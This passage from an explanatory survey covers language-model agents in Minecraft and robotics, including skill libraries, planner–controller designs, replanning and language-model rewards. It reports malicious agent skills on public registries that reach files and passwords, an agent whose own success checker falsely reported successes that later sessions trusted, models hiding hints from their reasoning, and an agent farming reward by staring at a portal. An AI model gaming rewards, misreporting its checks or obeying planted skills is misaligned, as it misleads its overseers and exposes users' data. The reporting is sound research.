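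However, the library contains only the procedures that Voyager has ready. GPT-4 can write new ones at any time, and Voyager solved nearly all of the transfer tasks without any stored skills. Deleting a dangerous skill would therefore slow such an agent down but might not prevent it from doing the same thing again.

A skill library can mislead people even about the procedures it stores. Names and descriptions can be wrong, and people reviewing hundreds of skills will be tempted to read them instead of the code. The code for Voyager's published skill `catchFiveFishSafely`, for example, doesn't check for monsters or the player's health. "Safely" may refer only to the lines that resume fishing after an interruption. Agents also rely on descriptions. Voyager uses them to search for programs, and agents that use Anthropic's format initially load only each skill's name and description, according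 to the Agent Skills website.

The code may also depend on things not visible in it. The invented `makeTorches` works only if there is a crafting table within 32 blocks, because `craftItem` looks for one. A reader would have to open `craftItem` to find this out. In the robot experiments, Gemini 3.6 Flash's typical program was 22 lines long but relied on another 137 lines from the library. Libraries also contained around a hundred skills that newer versions had replaced, so a reader had to know which version a program would use.

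An error by the judge can be even harder to spot, because the agent may save it as a fact. In one robot run without an outside judge, Opus 5 wrote its own program to check whether the robot had put an object in the right place. Opus 5 tested the checker on sixteen examples, but the object had not moved in any of the three failures among them. The checker later reported 699 successes, 91% of them wrong. Opus 5 recorded in its notes that the checker worked, and every later session relied on it. That run succeeded on 4.6% of its tests, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup. Someone reading the notes would have needed the recordings to discover that their claim about the checker was false.

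There are also too many publicly available skills for any group of reviewers to read. Li and colleagues counted about two million in 2026, up from 37,000 in their count that January. People added more than 33,000 on the busiest day. Some of the people publishing skills are also trying to deceive their readers.

A malicious skill can do a lot of damage because agents trust installed skills by default. Its instructions and scripts can access any files, network connections and passwords the agent can already use (*Beyond Maliciousness*, 2026). In March 2026, Cisco reported that a single campaign had placed more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public registry, making up about a fifth of everything on the site (*SKILLLITE*, 2026). A harmless-looking skill can also tell the agent to download a second skill that contains the attack, so reading only the first is not enough to detect it.

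Automatic scanners help, but their results vary widely. According to *Context Matters* (2026), the marketplaces' own scanners mark 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The difference could be due to the skills themselves or to a large number of false alarms. Two security researchers, with a third settling disagreements, checked 620 skills flagged by the scanner in *MalSkills* (2026) and confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed skills on three registries that already had security checks.

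*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a scan of 134,934 skills that found only 82 with a hidden malicious purpose. This category is narrower than "suspicious" because it excludes security-testing tools and skills that openly describe an attack. The same script for breaking into a computer may be a legitimate test or a crime, depending on who runs it and why.

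## How does JARVIS-1 plan for a controller that was trained separately?

Voyager's language model calls functions that people wrote by hand, so their effects are fairly predictable. JARVIS-1, which came out six months later, instead sends many of its instructions to a trained policy, which may fail or do something other than what it was instructed to do. Robotics researchers had already encountered this problem.

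### SayCan: useful steps and possible steps

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022) describes SayCan, a system in which a language model plans for a one-armed kitchen robot. If someone spills a drink and asks for help, a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the kitchen has none and the robot could not use one. SayCan therefore restricts the model to a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". The language model, Google's PaLM, gives each description a probability of being the right next step for the request. Another network, the value function, estimates how likely the robot is to complete each skill from its current situation. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its predicted reward is roughly the probability of success.

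For an instruction i and a situation s, SayCan picks the skill π, with description ℓ, that has the highest product

p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ)

where c means that the robot completes the skill. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
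| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

Based on the language model's scores alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that it cannot see. Multiplying those scores by feasibility favours looking for a sponge first. SayCan then adds this step to the text and scores every skill again. With a sponge now in view, the feasibility of picking it up might be 0.90, and that skill would score highest. The loop ends when "done" gets the highest score.

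In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of 101 requests, and the robot completed 74%. Without the value function, only 67% of the plans were suitable. The difference was largest for eleven requests that depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen, where the rate fell from 64% to 18%. When Ahn and colleagues gave whole requests to the robot's policy without a language model, the policy failed every time. After they added skills for using drawers, SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

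### From the screen to a short instruction

*JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used a similar division in Minecraft, but let the language model write its own plan instead of choosing from a list. The planner, which the paper calls a multimodal language model, consists of two networks. One is a version of GPT, which writes the plan and reads only text. The other, MineCLIP, learned from Minecraft videos and their captions to give matching text and video similar vectors. It compares the screen with about 1,000 short texts about the game, and the scaffold copies the closest matches, such as "I can see sheep in the acacia plains", into GPT's prompt. The scaffold also adds the player's inventory, location and surrounding landscape, which it gets from the game's data.

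GPT writes the plan as a series of function calls with comments. The plan for a wooden axe, for example, begins with a call to mine three logs. Another prompt then turns each line into an action, an item, a quantity, a tool and a brief description, such as "chop down trees to mine logs". GPT also checks the plan in advance and revises it if a step fails.

For collecting raw materials, the scaffold sends the brief description to STEVE-1, a policy that produces key presses and mouse movements based on the screen image. For crafting and smelting, the game environment carries out the recipe as a single action. According to the paper's main text, JARVIS-1 uses the same mouse and keyboard interface as people, but according to its appendix, crafting is an exception, so JARVIS-1 never has to drag planks across a crafting grid with the cursor.

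### How STEVE-1 learned to follow instructions

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) trained the VPT policy to follow instructions. This required recordings of play labelled with goals, which take a lot of work to make by hand, so it used hindsight relabelling. A program picks a random moment in a recording and treats whatever was happening then as the goal of the actions leading up to it. If a player ends up chopping a tree, the preceding actions become a demonstration of how to get to that point, even if the player had intended something else.

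The researchers fine-tuned VPT by imitation on 54 million frames labelled this way, about a month of play. Each goal was a MineCLIP vector for 16 frames, less than a second of video. They then trained a small network to turn a typed instruction into the vector of a matching video, using 2,000 instructions that people had paired with video and 8,000 more from GPT-3.5. The computing cost $60 in total.

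The resulting policy still tended to ignore its instructions and do what VPT would have done anyway. The solution was to score each possible action twice, with and without the goal, and combine the scores:

final score = (1 + λ) × score with the goal − λ × score without it

Suppose the instruction is to chop wood. Walking forward scores 3 with or without the goal because players walk all the time, while attacking scores 2.5 with the goal and 1 without it. If λ is 0, the policy walks. If λ is 5, walking still scores 3, but attacking scores 6 × 2.5 − 5 × 1 = 10, so the policy attacks the tree. STEVE-1 collected 15 times as much wood with this correction as without it. How strongly the controller follows a goal therefore depends partly on λ, which a programmer can change without retraining.

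STEVE-1 is also sensitive to wording. It collected an average of 9 blocks of dirt when told to "get dirt", but 27 when the prompt repeated the request in several different ways. It almost never succeeded when Lifshitz and colleagues used a video clip to ask directly for a tower or wooden planks. When they first prompted it to collect the materials and then switched to the final task, it built the tower in 50% of attempts and made planks in 70%. People worked out the order of those prompts, whereas JARVIS-1 uses GPT to plan the steps.

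### A memory of plans that worked

When a plan succeeds, the scaffold saves it with the task and the situation, including an image of the screen. Unlike Voyager's stored programs, these plans are examples for GPT to adapt. Wang, Cai and colleagues describe planning with this memory as

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p_η(z | x) × p_θ(y | x, z)

Here x is the task, y is a possible plan and z is a remembered case. The first factor is the relevance of z to x, and the second is the probability that GPT writes y given both. The sum covers the k most relevant memories. In practice, the scaffold puts the best-matching plans into the prompt and GPT writes one new plan.

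To find those plans, the scaffold compares the wording of the tasks and discards memories that are not similar enough. It then ranks the rest by how closely their images match the current screen:

p_η(z | x) ∝ CLIP(s_z)ᵀ CLIP(s_x)

CLIP turns the images s_z and s_x into vectors, and their product is large when the vectors point in similar directions. The image matters because there can be several ways to make the same thing. For instance, a player can get the wool for a bed from sheep or make it from spiders' string, and a plan that relies on sheep is more useful when sheep are nearby.

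Searching by the name of the task would not help with a task that JARVIS-1 has never completed. GPT therefore works backwards first. Take the task "craft 1 enchanting table with empty inventory":

1. GPT lists what the table requires, which is a book, diamonds and obsidian. Getting each of these becomes a task of its own.
2. It can then ask what those tasks require. Mining obsidian takes a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and two sticks. The researchers limit how many steps back it can go.
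3. The scaffold looks for these smaller tasks in memory. For each one it finds, it retrieves the plan whose image best matches the current screen.
4. GPT reads the retrieved plans and writes a plan for the whole task, which has more than 20 subgoals.

Unlike the subgoals in the MineRL reward, these come from GPT's knowledge of Minecraft, and GPT lists them only when it gets the task.

### Choosing what to practise

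Wang, Cai and colleagues filled the memory by having JARVIS-1 practise before the tests. In each round, they prompted GPT to choose tasks from a pool based on what the agent could already do. Several copies of the agent then attempted these tasks in separate worlds and saved their successful runs in a shared memory. After four rounds of practice on the whole pool, the memory held 425 runs. The networks' weights stayed the same throughout.

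JARVIS-1 chooses what to practise next from a pool of tasks. The paper describes this as JARVIS-1 proposing its own tasks, but it does so in a weaker sense than Voyager, which had no pool to choose from. JARVIS-1's choices mostly followed the usual progression from wooden tools to better ones. In hour-long attempts at a diamond pickaxe, agents that had practised in the order GPT chose did better than agents that had followed a human-written or random order.

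### Results by type of task

The researchers tested JARVIS-1 on about 200 tasks, nearly all of them at least 30 times in different worlds. The table gives average success rates for the eleven groups. "GPT alone" plans without feedback from the game. DEPS is an earlier planner from the same team that revises its plans but has no memory.

| Group | GPT alone | DEPS | JARVIS-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 27% | 80% | 89% |
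| Items from other kinds of wood | 24% | 69% | 77% |
| Stone | 20% | 69% | 89% |
| Iron | 3% | 17% | 35% |
| Gold | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| Diamond | 0% | 2.4% | 9% |
| Redstone | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| Blocks | 46% | 58% | 80% |
| Armour | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| Decoration | 17% | 30% | 47% |
| Food | 9% | 23% | 47% |

The researchers adapted the other agents by changing prompts and feedback, which suggests that all the agents used the same controller. If so, the differences between the columns come from planning and memory. But JARVIS-1 had practised, unlike DEPS, and its practice tasks probably overlapped heavily with the test tasks. In an experiment with different language models, each agent practised on all the task sets before the researchers tested it on some of them. JARVIS-1's scores are therefore those of an experienced agent, and are weaker evidence of how it would handle a task for the first time.

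The conditions were also easier than in a normal game. There were no hostile monsters, it was always daytime, and agents kept their belongings when they died and started with an iron axe in every task group except the two for wood. These conditions don't invalidate the comparison between agents, but JARVIS-1 would probably find diamonds less often in an ordinary world.

The sharp drop in success rates from stone to diamond is roughly what longer plans would produce. If each step works 90% of the time, a ten-step plan works about 35% of the time and a twenty-step plan about 12%. JARVIS-1 made a diamond pickaxe in 6.2% of the standard tests and 12.5% of the hour-long ones, since extra time lets the agent try again. Wang, Cai and colleagues attribute many of the failures on diamond tasks to the controller.

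### What each part contributes

The planner can name any item in the game. If a user asks JARVIS-1 for a jukebox, GPT will list the materials without retraining. Sending the word "jukebox" to STEVE-1 would achieve very little, since it follows only brief instructions that resemble its training data. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a model may identify a resource that a player needs but lack a policy that can recognise, reach and collect it.

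The controller, STEVE-1, can find a tree and chop it down, but it receives only the current step, with no information about what the wood is for. The long-term goal is in the planner's prompt. STEVE-1 may therefore get the same instruction and do the same thing whether the user wants a boat or a pickaxe.

Nobody trained GPT and STEVE-1 to work together. GPT learned mostly from text and STEVE-1 from recordings of play, and no reward reinforced the pair for reaching a distant goal. An agent can therefore acquire long chains of subgoals when a programmer connects two existing networks. Reinforcement learning may still have helped indirectly, since STEVE-1 performed best when Lifshitz and colleagues built it from a version of VPT already trained that way.

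### Later agents that keep the division

Much of the later work changes what passes between planner and controller. A sentence is a poor way to specify which of two sheep to attack, so *ROCKET-1* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) marks the target on the screen instead. GPT-4o chooses the next interaction, a second model marks the object, and a third outlines it and tracks it as the player moves. The controller receives the outline and a code for the type of action, such as mining or approaching. This agent found diamonds in 25% of 100 attempts, compared with 2% for DEPS with STEVE-1. However, it can't mark an object that is out of sight. To find a new sheep, the planner has to direct the controller towards other objects, which may not bring a sheep into view.

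*CrafterDojo* (2025), which rebuilds the design for the simpler game Crafter, instead limits the planner's instructions to mining, crafting or placing a named item. The same controller works with both a language-model planner and one built from hand-written rules.

Cheng and Chen (2026), in *WISE*, still use STEVE-1 but let the agent change the order of its tasks. GPT-4o looks at images from the player's travels and records facts such as that cows provide beef. A formula then gives each waiting task a priority:

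priority = 0.3 × urgency + 0.5 × relevance + 0.2 × (1 − distance)

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the list is to find water, collect logs and get beef, and the agent comes across a cow. Beef is last on the list, so its urgency is 0, but its relevance is 1 and the distance is close to 0, which gives a priority of about 0.7. Water has an urgency of 1, but with no known source nearby its priority is only 0.3, so the agent goes after the cow. This seemingly opportunistic switch comes from three weights that the researchers chose, although the knowledge about cows comes from a language model.

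*HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) returns to SayCan's idea of planning only what the controller can do. Its planner, GPT-4o, must choose from a list of subtasks, each with conditions for when it applies and visible signs of success or failure. The controller is a vision-language-action model that crafts items itself, using the mouse. It completed 67% of a set of crafting tasks. STEVE-1 completed none of them, which may explain why JARVIS-1 left crafting to the game environment. A separate network signals when a subtask seems finished, and the scaffold checks the result before moving on. On 14 long tasks, the full system reached the final goal 25.0% of the time, compared with 10.7% when the same controller switched subtasks after a fixed time.

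Some robotics systems also separate planning from control. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), one model plans, looks up information and checks whether each step has worked, while a vision-language-action model moves the robot. Google DeepMind has continued to update the two separately, announcing a new reasoning model in July (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*) and a new action model in November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

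Unlike STEVE-1, however, the action model in the 2025 system produces some of the subgoals itself. If a user asks the robot to pack for a trip to London, the planner checks the weather forecast and instructs the action model to put the rain jacket in the suitcase. The action model then generates shorter instructions for itself, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and sometimes individual gripper movements. Turning this feature on noticeably improved its progress on multi-step tasks.

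## Does replanning after failure show flexible reasoning about means and ends?

SayCan adds each step it chooses to its text as though the robot had already completed it. This works badly when the robot drops things. Later systems report the failure to the language model and prompt it for a new plan. When the new plan works, the agent seems to have kept its goal and found another way to reach it. But an agent can also recover with less flexible reasoning. It may try the same thing again, or the language model may have been trained on a guide that lists the step missing from the first plan.

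### Reporting failures to the planner

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) gives the planner written feedback without retraining it. After each action, the scaffold adds a line to the prompt about whether the action succeeded or which objects are in view. In some versions, the model can also output a question for a person to answer.

The researchers ran 120 tests with SayCan's kitchen robot. In some of them, people deliberately made the robot's skills fail. SayCan completed 30.8% of the tests. The completion rate rose to 48.7% when the planner received reports of success and failure, and to 60.4% when a person also listed the objects in view. On drawer tasks with interference, feedback raised the completion rate from 0% to 44.4%.

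Some of this improvement takes very little reasoning. If someone knocks a can out of the gripper, the robot only has to pick it up again. A more interesting test used blocks on a table. The instruction was to put any two blocks in a purple bowl, and the planner first chose a purple block that the researchers had made too heavy to lift. After the attempt failed, the planner received a hint explaining that the block was too heavy. The hint did not suggest an alternative, but the planner proposed finding a lighter block and completed the task. The lighter block was a new means to the same end, because the instruction still applied, though Huang and colleagues describe this as proposing a new goal.

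The planner did not always use its feedback. Sometimes it went on choosing skills that involved objects that weren't there.

### Describe, explain, plan and select

A report that a step failed may not be enough to fix a long plan, because the mistake may be several steps back. Getting a diamond in Minecraft, for example, takes at least 13 subgoals in the right order. In *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) address this problem with DEPS, which they developed before JARVIS-1. DEPS has the language model find the mistake before it writes a new plan.

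When the controller fails at a subgoal, a script turns the game's data into a short description d of the inventory and surroundings. The language model, OpenAI's Codex, writes an explanation e of what was wrong with the plan. The scaffold adds both to the previous prompt p, and Codex writes the new plan P:

p_t = p_{t−1} + d_t + e_t, then P_t = LM(p_t)

Here, + joins pieces of text. The prompt keeps the original task and the record of earlier failures, so the scaffold holds the goal constant while the plan changes.

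The last part of the cycle, "select", does not use the language model. If the plan allows several subgoals at once, such as killing a sheep or a cow for meat, a separate network estimates how long each would take from the current situation. With μ(g) as the estimate for subgoal g, the probability of choosing it is

exp(−μ(g)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′))

where the sum covers all the available subgoals. If the estimates were 1 for the sheep and 2 for the cow, the agent would choose the sheep 73% of the time. The selector raised average success across 71 tasks from 39% to 49%. DEPS therefore owes part of its ability to choose means that suit the situation to a network that learned to estimate time from recordings.

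Wang and colleagues also varied how many times DEPS could replan. The table shows success rates for five groups of tasks. Under "no fixed limit", DEPS could replan seven or eight times before the prompt became too long for Codex.

| Tasks | No replanning | 1 round | 5 rounds | No fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic items | 28.6% | 50.6% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Simple tools | 37.1% | 71.2% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
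| Hunting and food | 15.1% | 20.1% | 40.8% | 62.4% |
| Iron items | 0.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 12.6% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Replanning clearly matters, but each round adds both an explanation and another attempt, so we can't tell from the table how much the explanations contributed. Comparisons with other planners help a little. DEPS without its selector averaged 39%, compared with 26% for Code as Policies, which used the same model, and 22% for Inner Monologue, which used a different OpenAI model.

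The low diamond score comes mostly from the controller. In a text version of Minecraft that has the game's recipes but no movement to control, DEPS reached the diamond in 50% of attempts.

### Checking a plan and explaining a failure

JARVIS-1 has two chances to catch a mistake. The first is self-check, in which GPT goes through the plan before acting and predicts the inventory after each step. An example in the prompt is a plan for a wooden axe: mine three logs, cut them into twelve planks, make four sticks from two planks, and craft the axe. The predicted inventory is 3 logs, then 12 planks, then 10 planks and 4 sticks. The last step would fail because an axe requires a crafting table and the plan doesn't include one. Making a table takes four planks and leaves six, which is enough for the axe because it needs three.

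Catching the problem early can save a lot of time. A player who discovers deep underground that there is no wood left has to climb back to the surface.

If a step fails anyway, the scaffold sends the failed step and the inventory to GPT with a request to explain the failure. This is self-explanation. Three examples in the prompt can be put together to trace a repair:

1. The plan includes mining iron ore, but the player has nothing. The explanation is that iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, so the player must craft one first.
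2. Crafting the stone pickaxe fails too. It takes three cobblestones and two sticks, and the player has neither.
3. Making the sticks fails because the player has no planks.

A plan that fixes all of these problems starts with logs, works up to a stone pickaxe, and still ends with iron ore. Keeping the goal and adding each new step because something is missing from the inventory is what reasoning about means and ends should look like.

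However, the researchers wrote these explanations, including the recipes, as examples for GPT to imitate. If the player tries to mine iron ore without a pickaxe, GPT can copy the reason for the failure from its prompt.

### The broken pickaxe

Wang and colleagues compared JARVIS-1 with the version of VPT trained by reinforcement learning to make diamond pickaxes. When they extended play from 20 to 60 minutes, JARVIS-1's success rate rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. VPT's rose only from 2.5% to 3%, although they report that it had trained for 1.4 million episodes.

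The JARVIS-1 paper attributes the difference between JARVIS-1 and VPT to broken tools. Pickaxes wear out during long periods underground. When JARVIS-1's pickaxe broke, it made a new plan based on its inventory and crafted another. VPT tried to mine stone with unsuitable tools or crafted things it didn't need.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it in isolation. They could have switched off replanning after a breakage, for instance, or given both agents a new pickaxe whenever one broke. The two systems also differ in many other ways, some of which directly affect how they replace a pickaxe. JARVIS-1 crafts one with a single action, while VPT has to drag the materials into place with the mouse. JARVIS-1 also had its memory to draw on and played an easier game, starting with an iron axe and facing no hostile monsters.

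Another possible explanation for VPT's failure to replace its pickaxe is that its training gave it little reason to learn how. Baker and colleagues trained it in ten-minute episodes, so it never practised the later part of an hour-long game. They also rewarded only the first wooden, stone and iron pickaxe in each episode. A replacement earned no reward itself, although it could lead to more diamonds, which always did.

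JARVIS-1's improvement is also less remarkable than it looks. The paper's text gives the shorter test as 20 minutes, but its results table gives 36,000 steps, which is 30 minutes at the game's normal speed. An agent with a 6.2% chance of success in each half hour would succeed in 1 − 0.938² = 12% of hour-long games, close to the reported rate. The comparison shows that JARVIS-1 could still make progress late in the game and VPT mostly could not, but it doesn't show how much of that difference was due to replanning.

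### Reasoning or recall?

The case for reasoning is that the plan changes with the situation. When JARVIS-1's pickaxe breaks, what it has to collect depends on what it is carrying, so it doesn't repeat a fixed list. Nobody wrote a rule for each combination of broken tool and remaining materials.

Replanning after failure may be recall, because the internet is full of crafting guides. A model trained on text that says thousands of times that iron ore requires a stone pickaxe can produce the explanation and the missing step together. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 2, an open-source model with 70 billion parameters, did poorly as JARVIS-1's planner, especially on long tasks. They then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version on Minecraft text from the internet, and it did about as well as ChatGPT. The larger model apparently lacked knowledge of Minecraft more than general planning ability.

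The two explanations are partly compatible. A person who looks up a recipe still has to work out which ingredients are missing and what to collect first. *Plancraft* (2024) tests this planning by giving a model an inventory and an item to craft. In one set of results, Llama 70B succeeded in 91% of tasks that only required smelting, but in 7% of those that combined several types of recipe. Reasoning about means also includes recognising when there are none, and the models did this badly. When allowed to declare a task impossible, they often did so for tasks that could be solved.

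Ordinary Minecraft is a poor test of whether an agent is recalling or reasoning, because the remembered recipe is also the correct one. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the recipes, inventing new items, or using a game that did not exist when the model was trained. Recall should then mislead the agent or be no help, while an agent that reasons from what it observes should eventually recover.

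### What happened when researchers changed the rules

Results from 2023 and 2024 mostly favoured the sceptics. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% when it reviewed its answers without outside feedback. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, had GPT-4 colour the points of a network so that connected points had different colours. Criticising its own answers did not help GPT-4. Feedback from a program that could recognise correct answers did help, but mainly because it gave GPT-4 more attempts, and its content made little difference. The same could be true of DEPS, since the game reliably shows which plans fail.

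Kambhampati's group also tested GPT-4 on puzzles about stacking blocks. In a disguised version, they replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones but left the logic unchanged. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles and fewer than 5% of the disguised ones.

In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) made similar changes to the game Crafter. In one of their worlds, mining stone yields diamonds, and building a table requires two diamonds. They tested several GPT-4 agents, including ReAct, which chooses one action at a time, and a planning agent modelled on Voyager and JARVIS-1. An agent earns one point for each new achievement and gains or loses a tenth of a point when its health changes.

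| World | Agent modelled on Voyager and JARVIS-1 | ReAct | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 8.0 | 7.7 | 11.5 |
| Changed terrain | 9.5 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Changed materials and requirements | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| All types of change | −0.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 |

The planning agent coped with strange terrain, but its performance collapsed when materials behaved differently, which suggests that it relied heavily on remembered rules. DreamerV3's scores show that the altered worlds were playable, though it trained for a million steps in each one. ReAct used the same GPT-4 and its performance fell much less, so the planning agent's design was partly responsible for the collapse. The planning agent committed to several steps at a time and stored only its successes, so it kept no record of which familiar rules had failed.

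Missing information only partly explained ReAct's low score. In a world that combined changed survival rules with changed materials, ReAct scored 1.5. When Tang and colleagues put the true rules in its prompt, it scored 4.9, still well below the 7.9 it reached in ordinary Crafter with the rules supplied. GPT-4 could use unfamiliar rules, but much less well than familiar ones.

An agent that has to discover such rules also has to work out why an attempt failed. If it tries to make a table and gets nothing, it may have the wrong recipe or it may have performed the wrong action. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) points out that DECKARD, an earlier Minecraft agent, could not distinguish these two causes, and that another, Optimus-1, relied on its language model's unreliable self-corrections. For the altered Crafter worlds, *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) instead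 checks each proposed action against a model of how the world works before the agent takes it.

### Newer models in unfamiliar games

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, do better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary block puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that GPT-5 rivalled a dedicated planning program on standard problems. Disguising the words still lowered its performance, but by less than it had for earlier models. Recalling plans would not be enough to do this well on the disguised problems, but the models don't reason purely from the stated rules either, because then the disguise would make no difference.

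Unfamiliar games are a better comparison with game agents because the player has to discover the rules by acting. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed 20 text games with hidden, often counterintuitive rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work does not. Each agent plays a game five or ten times and can carry information from one attempt to the next.

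Claude Opus 5.5 had an average best score of 80.1 and GPT-6 Astra 76.2, compared with 84.3 for the top human result. Averaged over all attempts, however, Opus 5.5 scored 61.0 and the top human 53.5. People reached a higher best score because they tried more varied strategies and recovered from setbacks more often. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, Kimi K3 used each acceptance or rejection to decide which property of the food to test next. GPT-5 Mini, in one run, kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu.

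Improvement between attempts depended on the record the scaffold kept. Opus 5 gained 21.3 points between its early and late attempts when it could write and consult files. With no information from earlier attempts, its score fell slightly.

The agents still had trouble turning a rule into a plan. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, then filled the rooms in an order that left a later guest with nowhere to stay.

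*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of an agent changing its means in a world it could not have read about. The researchers put coding agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a newly made simulated island and described them as curious, but gave them no task. One agent decided to reach the highest point, the Spire, and failed. It had recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed on the ground, but it managed to place the rock when it tried again from a higher spot. It carried the rock to a summit near the Spire, climbed on it, jumped, and fell short. It then went back for a cube, threw it on top of the rock, added another, and reached the Spire from the stack.

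No crafting guide could have contained this solution. General knowledge must have helped, since standing on a pile of objects to reach higher is a familiar idea. The simulator also helped by giving the agent every object's exact position as text. But the agent had to discover which objects it could stack there, and it changed its plan several times in response to what happened.

Other recent tests also prevent the agent from looking up the answer. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) hides the properties that a task depends on and changes them each time, so the agent has to decide what to measure and when it has measured enough. SIMA 2 also has to play games it did not train on. *Reason to Play* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek V3.2 received a list of actions for a game but no rules. It considered which coloured object it might control, moved up, and concluded from the result that it was the dark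 blue one. Later it died when it touched a gold object, and it revised its account of the game.

### Do the stated reasons produce the new plan?

The argument that such runs show reasoning rests partly on what the model writes, and written reasons can be misleading. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A game agent could likewise give the missing pickaxe as the reason for its new plan while actually following a familiar sequence of steps.

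In DEPS and JARVIS-1, an explanation can at least affect the plan, because the model receives it before generating the plan. A researcher could test whether it does by replacing a correct explanation with a false one, such as that mining iron ore requires a bucket. If the new plan included a bucket, the explanation would have made a difference, but if it still included a stone pickaxe, the model would have been relying on something else. The DEPS experiment removed whole rounds of replanning, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

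Cloos and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on their agents' written memories. Most of the agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra blocks. The researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's files and asked it to build as many five-block towers as possible. Its average fell from six towers to two, the most that the original twelve blocks allow, while its scores on three other tasks did not change. Another agent had wrongly written that towers must be built by throwing blocks because placing them was unreliable. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this claim.

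These notes, true or false, therefore affected what the agents did. False lessons can also affect agents' actions in the games of Li and colleagues. After one failed attempt to combine ingredients into a gem, an agent added a rule to its prompt against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Agents may be able to recover from failure without explaining it. With Kimi K3, keeping the unedited record of past attempts led to better scores than having the model extract lessons from them. With Opus 5, however, two of the methods that rewrite experience had higher peak scores.

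Deleting a note shows that the agent was using the information in it, but not that the agent had good reasons for believing the note or that those reasons describe how the network reached its conclusion. One agent on the island observed that a ring flew farther than other objects and attributed this to an aerodynamic advantage from its stable shape, but the simulation has no air. The agent had compared throws made under different conditions and given an explanation that would have made sense on Earth.

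## How do language models judge success and supply rewards?

An agent can change its plan after a failure only if something detects the failure. In Minecraft, crafting failures are easy to detect because the item either appears in the inventory or doesn't. But the game has no counter for shelters, and a program that checked for a shelter would need a definition that covers caves, huts and treehouses. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because it needs a reward for the agent's attempts.

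*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides about 3,000 Minecraft tasks by whether a short program can check success from the game's data. For 1,581 of them, it can. The other 1,560, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, have no such check. By the end of 2023, researchers had developed four ways to supply the missing check with a language model or a similar network, and newer systems build on them.

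### Comparing a video with a sentence

The 2022 method uses MineCLIP, the network JARVIS-1 uses to describe the screen. Fan and colleagues trained it on 640,000 short YouTube clips, each paired with what the narrator was saying at the time.

To get a reward, the researchers compare the agent's last 16 frames with the goal and with several wrong goals. For "shear a sheep", the wrong goals might be "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". MineCLIP gives each sentence a probability of matching the video, and the reward is

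r = max(P_G − 1/N, 0)

where P_G is the probability for the real goal and N is the number of sentences. With four sentences, a random guess would give each one 0.25. If MineCLIP gives the real goal 0.70, the reward is 0.45. If it gives the real goal 0.20, the reward is 0. These details matter a great deal. When the researchers used P_G alone as the reward, success at milking cows fell from 64.5% to 8.6%.

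The formula worked for animals, which move around, but it caused trouble with fixed objects such as a Nether portal. An agent could learn to stare at the portal from a distance, because every moment with the portal in view earned more reward. For these tasks, Fan and colleagues switched to rewarding the change from one step to the next:

r_t = P_G,t − P_G,t−1

Over a whole attempt, these differences add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so an agent gets no extra reward for staring. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) describes a similar fix in DECKARD, whose controllers receive a MineCLIP reward only when the match reaches a new high for that attempt.

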